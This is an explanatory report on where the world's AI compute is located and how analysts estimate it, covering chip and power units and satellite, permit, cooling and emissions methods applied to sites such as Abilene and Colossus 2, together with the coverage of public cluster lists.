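# Where the world's AI compute is located, and how it is mapped

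## What counts as AI compute, and what does it mean to locate it?

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips designed for artificial intelligence. Companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centers, which are large buildings full of servers, with heavy power lines and cooling machinery. Developers use the chips to train AI models, run experiments, and answer users' requests. Nobody publishes a full list of where the chips are, so researchers, market analysts and governments estimate their locations from satellite images, permits, sales figures and other evidence.

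The facts people need from this map depend on why they want it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 large AI systems, points to governments that want to compare their standing in AI with that of other countries, and to planners who have to find the electricity. It also describes compute as a possible tool for governing AI. Jurisdiction matters for that purpose because a state can most easily inspect or restrict the chips on its own soil. The map also helps in assessing resilience, because if much of the world's AI capacity is on a few campuses, one fire, attack or failed substation could disable a noticeable part of it. A regulator may care mostly about which company uses a site, a detail that a grid planner can usually do without.

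### Chips, racks, buildings and campuses

An AI chip is very fast at multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), which is most of the work of training or running a neural network. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job. Pilz and colleagues use a reference list of AI hardware. If a chip isn't on the list, they look for low-precision number formats (16-bit or 8-bit), circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, very fast memory, and a record of having trained a notable model. These criteria exclude the general-purpose processors (CPUs) that run ordinary servers.

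The chips sit in servers alongside CPUs, memory and network equipment, and the servers sit in racks, which are tall metal cabinets. In some recent systems, the whole rack works as one machine. For example, Nvidia says its GB200 NVL72 has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts.

That is far more than most data centers supply to a rack. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) covered more than 800 owners and operators. Their most common figure for a typical rack was still 4 to 5 kilowatts, and about three quarters had no rack at 30 kilowatts or above. One GB200 rack therefore needs as much power as about 25 ordinary ones. The average across facilities passed 11 kilowatts for the first time, but a handful of very dense new sites account for much of the rise, and without them the average is 7.8 kilowatts.

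Nearly all of this power ends up as heat, which at such densities is hard to remove with fans alone. In Lenovo's version of the GB300 rack, the successor to the GB200, liquid removes 118 kilowatts and air removes 18. The heat then has to leave the building, which is why most new AI data centers have rows of chillers or cooling towers outside. Amazon's standard buildings are an exception, with no obvious external cooling when viewed from above, even though they can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

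A campus is a group of such buildings on one piece of land, usually with shared power equipment. A GPU cluster is a set of networked AI chips on one campus that counts as a single system. The research institute Epoch AI runs the databases that are the main public source on individual sites. Its *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) calls a cluster an "AI supercomputer" only if high-bandwidth networking links its chips.

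### One site in every unit

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI runs its models, is a convenient example because it has eight nearly identical buildings. Epoch AI has a record of 100,800 Nvidia B300 GPUs there, dated to the day it estimates the third and fourth buildings came into use. That makes about 50,000 GPUs per building and about 400,000 for the site, or about 5,600 racks of 72.

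Converting a number of chips into operations per second starts with the data sheet. Nvidia lists 720 petaflops for a GB200 rack at 8-bit precision (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), or 10 for each of its 72 GPUs, and the B300 is about as fast at this precision. The listed figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that doubles the speed by skipping part of the arithmetic. Most of the largest training runs probably don't use it, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, so the usable peak is 5 petaflops per GPU. For 400,000 chips, that comes to 2 × 10^21 operations per second.

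Such numbers are hard to picture, and most maps use H100-equivalents (H100e) instead. One H100e is the peak 8-bit performance of a single Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, or 1.979 petaflops without sparsity. A B200 or B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e. Abilene therefore has about a million H100e, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile of the site, gives 1,019,000.

A data center's power can refer to its IT power, its total facility power or its actual consumption. IT power is the most that the servers, storage and network equipment can draw. At Abilene, this is 103 megawatts (MW) per building and 824 MW in all, or about 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other IT equipment. Total facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of total facility capacity to IT capacity is called "peak PUE". Epoch AI's figures for Abilene imply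 a ratio of about 1.4, so the whole site needs roughly 1,150 MW. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers draw 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, which for Abilene would mean 700 to 900 MW.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) ordinarily means a ratio of energy used over a period, typically a year. It tends to be a little lower than the peak ratio because cooling uses the most power on hot days. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Facilities in the survey by Donnellan and colleagues reported an average of 1.52. Weighting facilities by size lowers the average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), because big new sites have proportionally less overhead. For peak PUE, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers for themselves or for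 cloud customers) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Applying the survey average of 1.52 to a site where 1.2 is right would overstate its power demand by about a quarter.

Labels cause errors at least as large. A "GB200" is strictly a module of one CPU and two GPUs, but trade sources that report 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 single GPUs. The stock-market filing of SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, lists one cluster there at 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the servers alone and counts 239 MW of IT power.

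### Why equal power does not mean equal compute

Five sites lead Epoch AI's database both in IT power and in compute, but in a different order:

| Site | IT power (MW) | Thousand H100e | H100e per MW | Chip owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,180 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818 | 790 | Amazon | Anthropic |
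| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019 | 1,240 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 | 770 | 1,140 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769 | 1,210 | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI |

New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less compute, because Amazon fills it mainly with its own Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the first seven buildings at nearly 500,000 chips but only 300,000 H100e. Those buildings held more chips than all of Abilene but had less than a third of its compute, so a chip count alone misleads even more than a power figure.

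Efficiency also changes with each chip generation, sometimes within one campus. At Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia, the data center company DayOne had two buildings running by the end of 2024, with about 680 H100e per megawatt. The four that opened in October 2026 have about 1,300, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*. Nvidia advertises 700,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision for a 100 MW site with its Rubin chips, which is about 3,500 H100e per megawatt, or half that if the figure assumes sparsity. A map drawn in megawatts will therefore understate the compute at the newest sites relative to the old ones.

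H100e has a weakness too, because it measures only peak arithmetic speed. Slow networking or immature software can keep a training run well below that peak. Pilz and colleagues cite an analysis that found AMD's MI300X less useful for large training runs than the H100, despite its higher theoretical speed. When a trained model answers users, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has a seventh of the H100's raw computing power but roughly matches it on some of this work. A country with many H20s could therefore serve more users than its H100e total suggests.

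### Location, ownership, use, power supply and status

The simplest meaning of "where" is the chips' physical location, which is also the easiest to establish. In a recent snapshot of 96 sites, Epoch AI listed the country for all of them and a street address for 82. It named a chip owner for 86 and a user for 71, and rated its confidence in many of those names.

The building and the chips often belong to different companies. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the data center, Oracle owns the chips in it, and OpenAI uses them. In Epoch AI's database, "owner" always means the owner of the chips. At Nusajaya, which has 473 MW of IT power and an estimated 584,000 H100e, nobody outside the deal seems to know who owns the chips. Researchers can therefore map the site by country with some confidence, but not by company.

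The user may be in another country or may be a competitor of the owner. Anthropic, for example, uses the Colossus 1 site of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which develops rival models. In the United Arab Emirates, Epoch AI lists a Stargate site whose chips belong to the Emirati company G42 and whose user is OpenAI, with a projected 2 million H100e by the start of 2028. That capacity is Emirati by location and ownership but American by user. Fortune (2025), in a report on Johor's data center boom, explains that language models can be trained thousands of miles away because no customer is waiting for a response, whereas online games and stock trading need servers near their users because milliseconds count.

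A data center's electricity may also be generated somewhere else. The chips of Colossus 2 are in Tennessee, but many of the gas turbines that power them are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Medium-voltage lines carry the power to the buildings, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects. This is called behind-the-meter generation because the power reaches the site without passing through the public grid's meter. A grid operator's figures for Memphis would therefore not include it, and the turbines in Mississippi are outside the territory of Tennessee's air-quality regulators.

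Then there is the question of whether the chips are running yet. Epoch AI's timeline for Abilene shows how much the date matters:

- On March 24, 2026, four buildings looked complete from above, but Epoch AI counted only two as operational, with 206 MW.
- By late May it counted four, with 412 MW.
- On September 10 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings, or 618 MW.
- The last two enter the count on November 1 as an estimate, which Epoch AI derived from the time an earlier building took.

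So the full 824 MW, and therefore the rounded figure of one million H100e, still depends partly on an inference about two buildings. Projections are even less certain. New Carlisle would grow to 1,925 MW in early 2028 if fourteen more buildings open on schedule. The companies behind a planned site can also change. Epoch AI reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI had pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and the database now lists a "Crusoe Abilene Expansion" with Microsoft as both owner and user.

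### Where one site ends

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run AI chips and share a chip owner or a facility operator. It sets no hard limit on distance but uses a rule of thumb of less than 10 km, and the buildings need not have a network link between them. In the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, researchers looking at part of Meta's Prometheus found Amazon and Microsoft sites close by. Because the sites don't share an owner or operator, Epoch AI counts them as separate data centers in its database, although a regional power failure could hit all of them at once.

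Pilz and colleagues chose a narrower boundary, the "contiguous campus", over three alternatives. A single building was too small a unit, because fast networks often join chips in several buildings. A fixed radius of two or five miles was unworkable, because they did not know the exact position of most of the systems in their dataset. The third option was to ignore distance and count any set of chips that can train a large model together as one unit. This comes closest to how developers use the hardware, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have spread training runs over several campuses, but it requires details of the network between sites that companies almost never publish. Even the campus rule was hard to apply, and the dataset marks 20 systems as possibly spanning more than one campus and 8 as probably doing so.

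Where one draws a site's boundary matters little for national totals, because the chips stay in the same country, but it can decide which site is the world's largest. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Project Rainier, the hardware Amazon runs for Anthropic, as a single AI data center spanning Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Epoch AI lists New Carlisle in Indiana separately from two Amazon sites in Mississippi that Anthropic also uses. If the Mississippi sites are part of Rainier, the three together have about 1.5 million H100e on Epoch AI's estimates and projections for 2026, level with Colossus 2. But Cleanview treats Colossus 1 and 2 as a single campus of four properties in two states, which puts the Memphis campus ahead with about 1.75 million.

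## How is one AI data center found and measured from satellite images and permits?

Most public figures for the size of individual AI data centers are based on overhead images and documents that companies must file with local authorities. Epoch AI publishes its procedure. Its analysts locate the buildings, count the cooling equipment around them, estimate electrical power from the cooling, and estimate the number of chips from the power. They usually know the location for certain, but the chip count often depends on a guess about which chips the owner was buying when the building opened.

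### From a county name to a campus

A search usually starts with a written source, such as a company announcement, a news story or an entry in a commercial database. For Amazon's sites in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts started with a New York Times report that some of the buildings were in Madison County. They searched the county in Google Earth until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land, with buildings that could be data centers. The design matched images of an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* now lists five operating buildings there, with 284 MW of IT power and an estimated 214,000 H100e. When a search fails, the analysts use AI tools to look for documents with a more exact address, often a permit.

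From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI therefore looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from a research group that also analyzes images of nuclear sites, explains how to recognize each of them:

- Cooling units have fans on top. Cooling towers have a few large fans, several feet across, while air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small ones.
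- Backup generators, mostly diesel, are long thin boxes in regular rows beside the building. They have no fans, which separates them from chillers.
- A substation in the United States is usually an open gray lot with steel frames, transformers and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be inside a building.

A large building with only trucks and loading areas along its edges is probably a warehouse.

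The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centers from images alone, because the buildings may be too generic to recognize without a prior lead. The Madison County search fits that view, since Epoch AI knew the county, the owner, and what the owner's buildings look like before it started looking. Analysts mainly use images to confirm and measure sites that somebody has already mentioned, so they tend to miss the others. Large campuses rarely go unnoticed, but Epoch AI concedes that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute, and some of these occupy ordinary commercial buildings with few of the usual signs of a data center.

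### Dating the construction

Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are free and frequent, but each pixel is ten meters across. That is enough to see when builders clear the land or finish a roof. Counting fans requires pixels of about 30 centimeters or less. A recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Analysts therefore follow construction with the free images and buy sharper ones sparingly. Epoch AI's records list five high-resolution images for Abilene and three for the Madison site.

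It is harder to tell when a building that looks finished has started operating. In an image of Abilene from September 26, 2025, cars were parked in neat rows beside Building 1, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. Oracle had begun delivering racks in June. Epoch AI judged that three months was long enough to install about 50,000 chips and concluded that only Building 1 was fully running. At Meta's site in Utah, Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites colored smears on many of the cooling fans as strong evidence of operation. Many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning blade appears in a different place in each color.

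Where such clues are missing, the date comes from a comparison with another building. Epoch AI used this method to estimate November 1 for Abilene's last two buildings. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and Building 3 supposedly took another seven months. But the same record lists Building 3 as opening in late May, eight months after September, which would put Building 8 in late November. An error of a few weeks matters little for an annual map, but at Abilene it moves about 250,000 H100e from one month to the next.

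Satellite images can also conflict with a company's account. Khazna, a data center developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced a 100 MW site in Ajman in October 2024 and promised that it would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from April 3, and later images showed the steel frame nearing completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The same April statement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the images much better.

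### What permits and other filings add

A US data center normally needs an air permit for its backup diesel generators because they pollute. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, and the generators' total capacity is then a fair estimate of the site's power. Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less true at the largest AI data centers, some of which have much less backup than they would need at peak. Gas turbines also require an air permit.

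Permit applications often include details that satellites cannot see, such as the facility's owner, its blueprints, and how many buildings the company plans to build on land it has not yet cleared. Epoch AI also uses other filings, such as a tax abatement agreement for Crusoe's Goodnight data center. In this type of contract, a local government gives up some tax revenue to attract an investment. At Abilene, a Texas building filing listed December 24, 2025, as the completion date for four data halls. Epoch AI used that date as the start of operation for Building 2 after a mid-January image showed the building finished.

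Utilities also sometimes publish useful figures. In July 2024 the Memphis utility marked two substations for xAI's Colossus 1 on a Google Earth image and labeled them 8 MW and 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a third substation, about the same size as the larger one, would also supply about 150 MW. A May 2025 statement from the utility supports this by describing a new substation for an additional 150 MW. The substation labeled 150 MW was actually supplying 142 MW.

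Permits show what a company plans to build, and those plans can change. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, work on the second phase paused in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* reports that by May 2026 the builders had replaced the ground preparation for the original design with new grading for nine buildings. An analyst working from the original drawings would have mapped buildings that Microsoft no longer planned to build. Outside the United States, permits in many places are not available online.

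Epoch AI bases its forecasts on construction progress and permit schedules, and some of them can now be checked. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Fairwater Wisconsin would open its first phase in March 2026 and be complete by September 2027. Building 1 opened on April 16, 2026, and the current estimate for the last buildings is May 2028. Epoch AI also expected total facility power to pass 1 GW at Colossus 2 in February 2026 and at Abilene in July. On its later figures, Colossus 2 passed 1 GW between April and June, and Abilene did so only in November, with its last two buildings. All of these forecasts were too early, by about a month for the building closest to completion and by eight months for the one furthest off. A map of planned compute therefore probably overstates how much will be running by a given date.

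### From fans to megawatts

Because the servers' power ends up as heat, the size of the cooling system limits how much equipment a building can run. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The inputs are the type of equipment and features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter, and the area the unit covers. The output is the heat that one unit can remove. Two formulas then lead to the power of the site:

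IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead covers heat from power supplies and lighting, so total cooling capacity is somewhat larger than IT power but smaller than total facility power.

For one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate of cooling capacity is within 1% of the figure implied by a permit document. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, from which the model estimates a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. The permit document lists a nominal capacity of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, and one ton is 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow corresponds to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW.

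The match confirms only the cooling capacity. With an overhead between 1.0 and 1.2, the published formula alone would give the building 175 to 210 MW of IT power, more than twice the 79 MW that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists for each building on the site. Spare capacity may explain part of the gap, because operators often install extra cooling units in case one fails.

### From chips to megawatts, and back

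Sometimes a company discloses its chips, and then the calculation can skip the cooling:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI chose it after consulting experts and studying Nvidia's reference design for the GB200 rack, and uses it for every type of chip. Multiplying the 210 MW of server power in SpaceX's filing for Colossus 2 by this factor gives 239 MW of IT power. The filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors for that cluster, or about 1.9 kW of server power per chip. At 5 petaflops each, the chips equal 278,000 H100e.

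Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model, but companies rarely publish the numbers it needs. For most sites the analysts have to run the calculation backward and infer the chips from the power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Here chip power is the rated power of the chip alone, and server overhead accounts for the processors, memory and networking around it. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI works out the server overhead from data sheets. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses a single factor of 1.74, the product of the two overheads for Nvidia's GB200 rack. A chip rated at 500 watts would count as 870 watts, so 100 MW of IT power would support about 115,000 of them. This assumes that the equipment around each chip adds about the same proportion of power in Google's and Amazon's servers as in Nvidia's.

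The formula also requires the type of chip, which can't be seen from outside. Epoch AI has a separate database of which companies have bought which chips over time. Epoch assumes that chips enter service about three months after the sale. For a Google building that opens in early 2026, it assumes a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7. For a Microsoft building that was running by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200.

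This assumption can matter more than anything in the satellite image. The database gives each of the five existing or expected buildings in Omaha the same 79 MW:

| Omaha building | Opening | Thousand H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 111 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 304 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 401 |

The last building has ten times the compute of the first, entirely because of the chips that Google is likely to have at each date. If Google replaced the old chips in Building 1 with new ones, the building's compute could rise several times with little or no change on the outside.

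There is also a risk of circular reasoning. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chips from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and Amazon's chips partly from its analysis of Amazon's data centers. If it used those estimates to work out what is inside the same buildings, the results would seem to confirm the analysis they came from. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of its chip database for this purpose.

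### Six figures for one building in Abilene

Epoch AI had six sources for the total facility power of one building at Abilene. Some reported the power directly, and others allowed Epoch AI to estimate it from the cooling or the chip model. The results ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW, near the bottom of that range, to be the most trustworthy and consistent value. Across eight buildings, the difference between the lowest and highest figures is about 400 MW, which is more than all the IT power now operating at Fairwater Wisconsin.

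Later evidence favors the lower end. Crusoe had reported 103 MW of IT power per building, which corresponds to 147 MW of total facility power if the peak PUE is about 1.4. Epoch AI noted that Oracle's later figure of 618 MW for six buildings is exactly six times 103. The two figures may not be independent, because Crusoe built the site for Oracle's chips and both companies may be repeating the same design figure. Even so, the match makes 190 MW hard to defend unless the overhead is unusually large.

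### How large the errors are

Specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it knew the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value.

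That range probably understates the error for new sites, because Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data. The largest error was bigger before the tuning. Another Epoch AI analysis found that 80% of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 100 MW, there is therefore an 80% chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

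Errors of this size are too large to establish from the cooling model alone whether Prometheus, at 676 MW, is really larger than Fairwater Atlanta, at 636 MW. National totals should be more reliable than rankings of sites, because unrelated errors partly cancel when added together. But if the 1.14 overhead or the assumed chip generation is wrong for one company, it is wrong at all of that company's sites. Those errors don't cancel, so the total for a country where the company dominates will be off too.

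Colossus 2 provided a better test because the company's figures appeared after the estimates. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) counted 119 air-cooled chillers in an image from August 22, 2025, and estimated their cooling capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200 chips. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in an image from September 8 and also estimated 200 MW. SpaceX's filing later gave approximately 110,000 chips, almost exactly the paper's estimate. By Epoch AI's conversion, those chips need 239 MW of IT power, so the 200 MW estimate was about a sixth too low, though xAI may have added chillers before the cluster opened in October.

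The same kind of count can show that a claim is premature. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images suggested only 350 MW of cooling at the site. Epoch AI's record for that month lists 239 MW in operation and more cooling under construction. By mid-June, Epoch AI estimated 946 MW of IT power from the chip figures in the filing. Its cooling model gave about 850 MW and its turbine count about 900 MW, so estimates from two separate kinds of equipment roughly agreed.

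The most serious error on record came from misidentifying cooling equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Fairwater Wisconsin, it mistook the large fans of air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. Evaporating water carries away much more heat than dry air does, so a fan of a given size provides far less cooling in a condenser than in a cooling tower. The current estimate for Building 1 is 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the first result. The mistake was noticeable because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a misreading that inflated the estimate by 50% would be much harder to notice.

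The standard buildings of Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips, present the opposite problem. They have no visible cooling, so Epoch AI's cooling model cannot measure them. For the Madison site, the database lists the cooling type as unknown and relies instead on images, filings, third-party reports and chip efficiency. The site's projection also seems to contain a mistake. When two more buildings open in March 2027, the compute rises from 214,000 to 300,000 H100e, but the IT power stays at 284 MW. At the first five buildings' ratio of power to compute, it should be close to 400 MW. Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become less practical as racks get denser.

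### Heat and exhaust

Cooling equipment shows a site's capacity, but thermal images are a better guide to how much of it is in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses video and thermal images from drones to check whether a building is operating and to identify its cooling and power equipment. Drones can capture details that a satellite directly overhead would miss, but someone has to fly one near each site.

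Satellites can also record heat. SatVu, which sells thermal images, released one of a large US data center and said the warmth of the chillers and transformers showed which parts of the facility were active and which were dormant. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* identifies the facility as a cryptocurrency mine. Bitcoin machines and AI chips both turn electricity into heat, so a thermal image can show that a site is running but not what it is running. An analyst still needs permits, company statements or some knowledge of the owner to count the site as AI compute.

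SatVu's newer satellite, HotSat-2, went into orbit in March 2026. UP42, an image seller, offers SatVu's pictures at a resolution of 3.5 meters, and its catalog page *SatVu* shows one of a data center in Abilene. A 5.5-meter fan is less than two pixels wide in such images, so they would be little use for counting fans, but they could help show whether a bank of chillers is working. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imagery and radar as subjects for future research. Radar works through clouds, which often block ordinary images in rainy regions.

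Sites that generate their own power with gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of toxic pollutants that satellites can measure. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) measured the NOx from the turbines that supply Colossus 2. It used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that stays above the same part of the Earth and scans the contiguous United States every hour. TEMPO measures the amount of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, in the column of air above each pixel. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometers, so TEMPO cannot pick out individual turbines.

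The average amount of nitrogen dioxide within 10 km of the plant rose by 50% from the spring and summer of 2025, before it started, to the same months of 2026. The highest values moved from Memphis to the area just north of the turbines. Gauld and colleagues checked two other explanations. A conventional power plant 1.5 km away emitted only about 20 kg of NOx per hour in both periods, and the wind had weakened by only about 15%, too little to explain the change.

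To turn this into an emission rate, the researchers took the cloud-free images from each two-week period and rotated them so that the wind always blew in the same direction. Averaging the images reduced the random noise and made the plume stand out. They subtracted the pattern of pollution from before the turbines arrived, measured the amount of gas in slices across the plume, and multiplied it by the wind speed. They then tested the method on seven US power plants with monitors in their smokestacks. The satellite figures for those plants were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so the researchers scaled up the Colossus 2 results by that factor.

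The plume first became detectable in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kg of NOx per hour, about two months after Epoch AI's date for the first cluster. After February 2026, emissions averaged 870 ± 165 kg per hour, with a peak of around 1,250 in August. Based on the permit, the site's 41 permanent turbines would emit only about 47 kg per hour, so the measured average was about 19 times as high. The permanent turbines were to have catalysts that remove most of the NOx, but because of construction delays, the site was still relying on temporary turbines. In late July, only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had catalysts.

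The correction matters because the average before scaling was 489 kg per hour. The correction also comes from plants in remote areas, where Gauld and colleagues estimated background pollution differently than they did near Memphis. Still, even the uncorrected figures show a large increase.

The method has narrow uses for measuring compute. Emissions lagged behind the installed turbine capacity, which suggests that xAI ran only part of the fleet at times. Permits and turbine counts would not have shown this. But the link between exhaust and electricity depends on the pollution controls. At the permitted 47 kg per hour, TEMPO would have detected nothing, even if the turbines had supplied just as much power. The method also can't measure a data center on the public grid, which has no plume of its own. Similar instruments on other satellites cover the whole world, so the method could be used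 to find large, poorly controlled gas plants in countries with few public records.

### The guide and the paid model

The Federation of American Scientists' guide explains how to read the images and leaves the power calculations to Epoch AI. Its author contributed to Epoch AI's image annotations, so the guide is not an independent audit of the database. It is more cautious about what images can establish. It reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The guide concludes that imagery is better suited to verifying construction than to measuring compute.

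The guide also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type and their power consumption from them. At Colossus 2, however, counting chillers gave a good estimate of power and, once the chip type was known, of the number of chips. The images still don't show the chip type. As a partial remedy, the guide suggests looking at images taken before the roof goes on, when the foundations may show how many rows of racks are planned.

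Floor area offers a simpler way to estimate power. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), a study of 403 sites, found that total facility power averaged about 1,600 watts per square meter. The researchers bought their site list from the directory company Baxtel and checked locations and building outlines against aerial images. They modeled power using floor area for only six sites, because the directory already listed power for the other 397. They could not separate AI from other computing.

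An average like this would underestimate power at the densest AI sites. The warehouse that xAI bought for Colossus 2 has a floor area of about a million square feet (93,000 square meters), which at 1,600 watts per square meter would mean about 150 MW. Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 490 MW in April 2026, when construction of the cooling for a second building was only beginning.

The *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial product from the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, uses much of the same evidence on a far larger scale. The firm says it tracks more than 5,000 data centers through property records, permits, power use, public-records requests and satellite images. Image-recognition software speeds up the work by flagging new grading, foundations and steel. The firm estimates who operates and who uses each building, and it compares the power available with the chips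 that companies have bought. Buyers, including cloud companies, equipment makers and investors, receive a spreadsheet with quarterly updates.

Epoch AI covers far fewer sites, although its *AI data centers* now includes sites abroad, such as Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Its advantage is that anyone can look up a building, see the image and the filing behind the number, and find a mistake such as the one in the Madison projection. With the paid model, outsiders mostly see the conclusions. For example, SemiAnalysis has disputed an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW of US data center capacity due in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis says its image model finds more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest hyperscalers alone. The correct count at Colossus 2 is a reason to take this claim seriously, but a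 reader without a subscription cannot check the list of sites behind it.

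## How complete are the public lists of AI clusters and data centers?

The public lists are all incomplete, but readers without access to a commercial database have to rely on them. The oldest is the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that began in 1993. Epoch AI has since published a list of GPU clusters and a list of AI data centers. It estimates that the data center list covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% chance that the true share is between 30% and 79%.

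### The Top500

Owners join the Top500 voluntarily by running LINPACK, a benchmark that measures how fast a computer solves a large system of linear equations, and submitting the score. Pilz and colleagues point out that a LINPACK run takes a machine and its engineers away from work that earns money, so the cloud companies that own many of the largest AI systems have little reason to do one. Some publish promotional blog posts instead, but are often vague about the number and size of their largest systems. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions.

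LINPACK is also a poor test of AI hardware. It requires 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI models mostly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and a computer that is good at one may be mediocre at the other. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar LINPACK scores, at 5.6 × 10^17 and 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second. But Fugaku has no GPUs, and Eagle is almost seven times as fast at 8-bit precision. MLPerf, a benchmark designed for AI, is a better test, but few owners submit results.

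### Searching the web for GPU clusters

In 2025 Pilz and colleagues tried to find the systems that owners had not submitted anywhere. Their software ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows, and also searched country by country. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract the name and chip count of any system mentioned in the more than 20,000 resulting web pages. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the researchers checked by hand. They also added systems from the Top500, MLPerf results, reports on how developers had trained particular models, and a list of GPUs for rent.

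To qualify, a system needed at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI system at the time it started running. In March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100e. The analysis used 470 of the dataset's 825 entries. The researchers excluded 113 planned systems and 92 possible duplicates, along with entries that were too small, too uncertain or possibly spread over several sites. More than 95% of the systems have a performance figure and a start date, but many have no location, which limits the dataset's use as a map.

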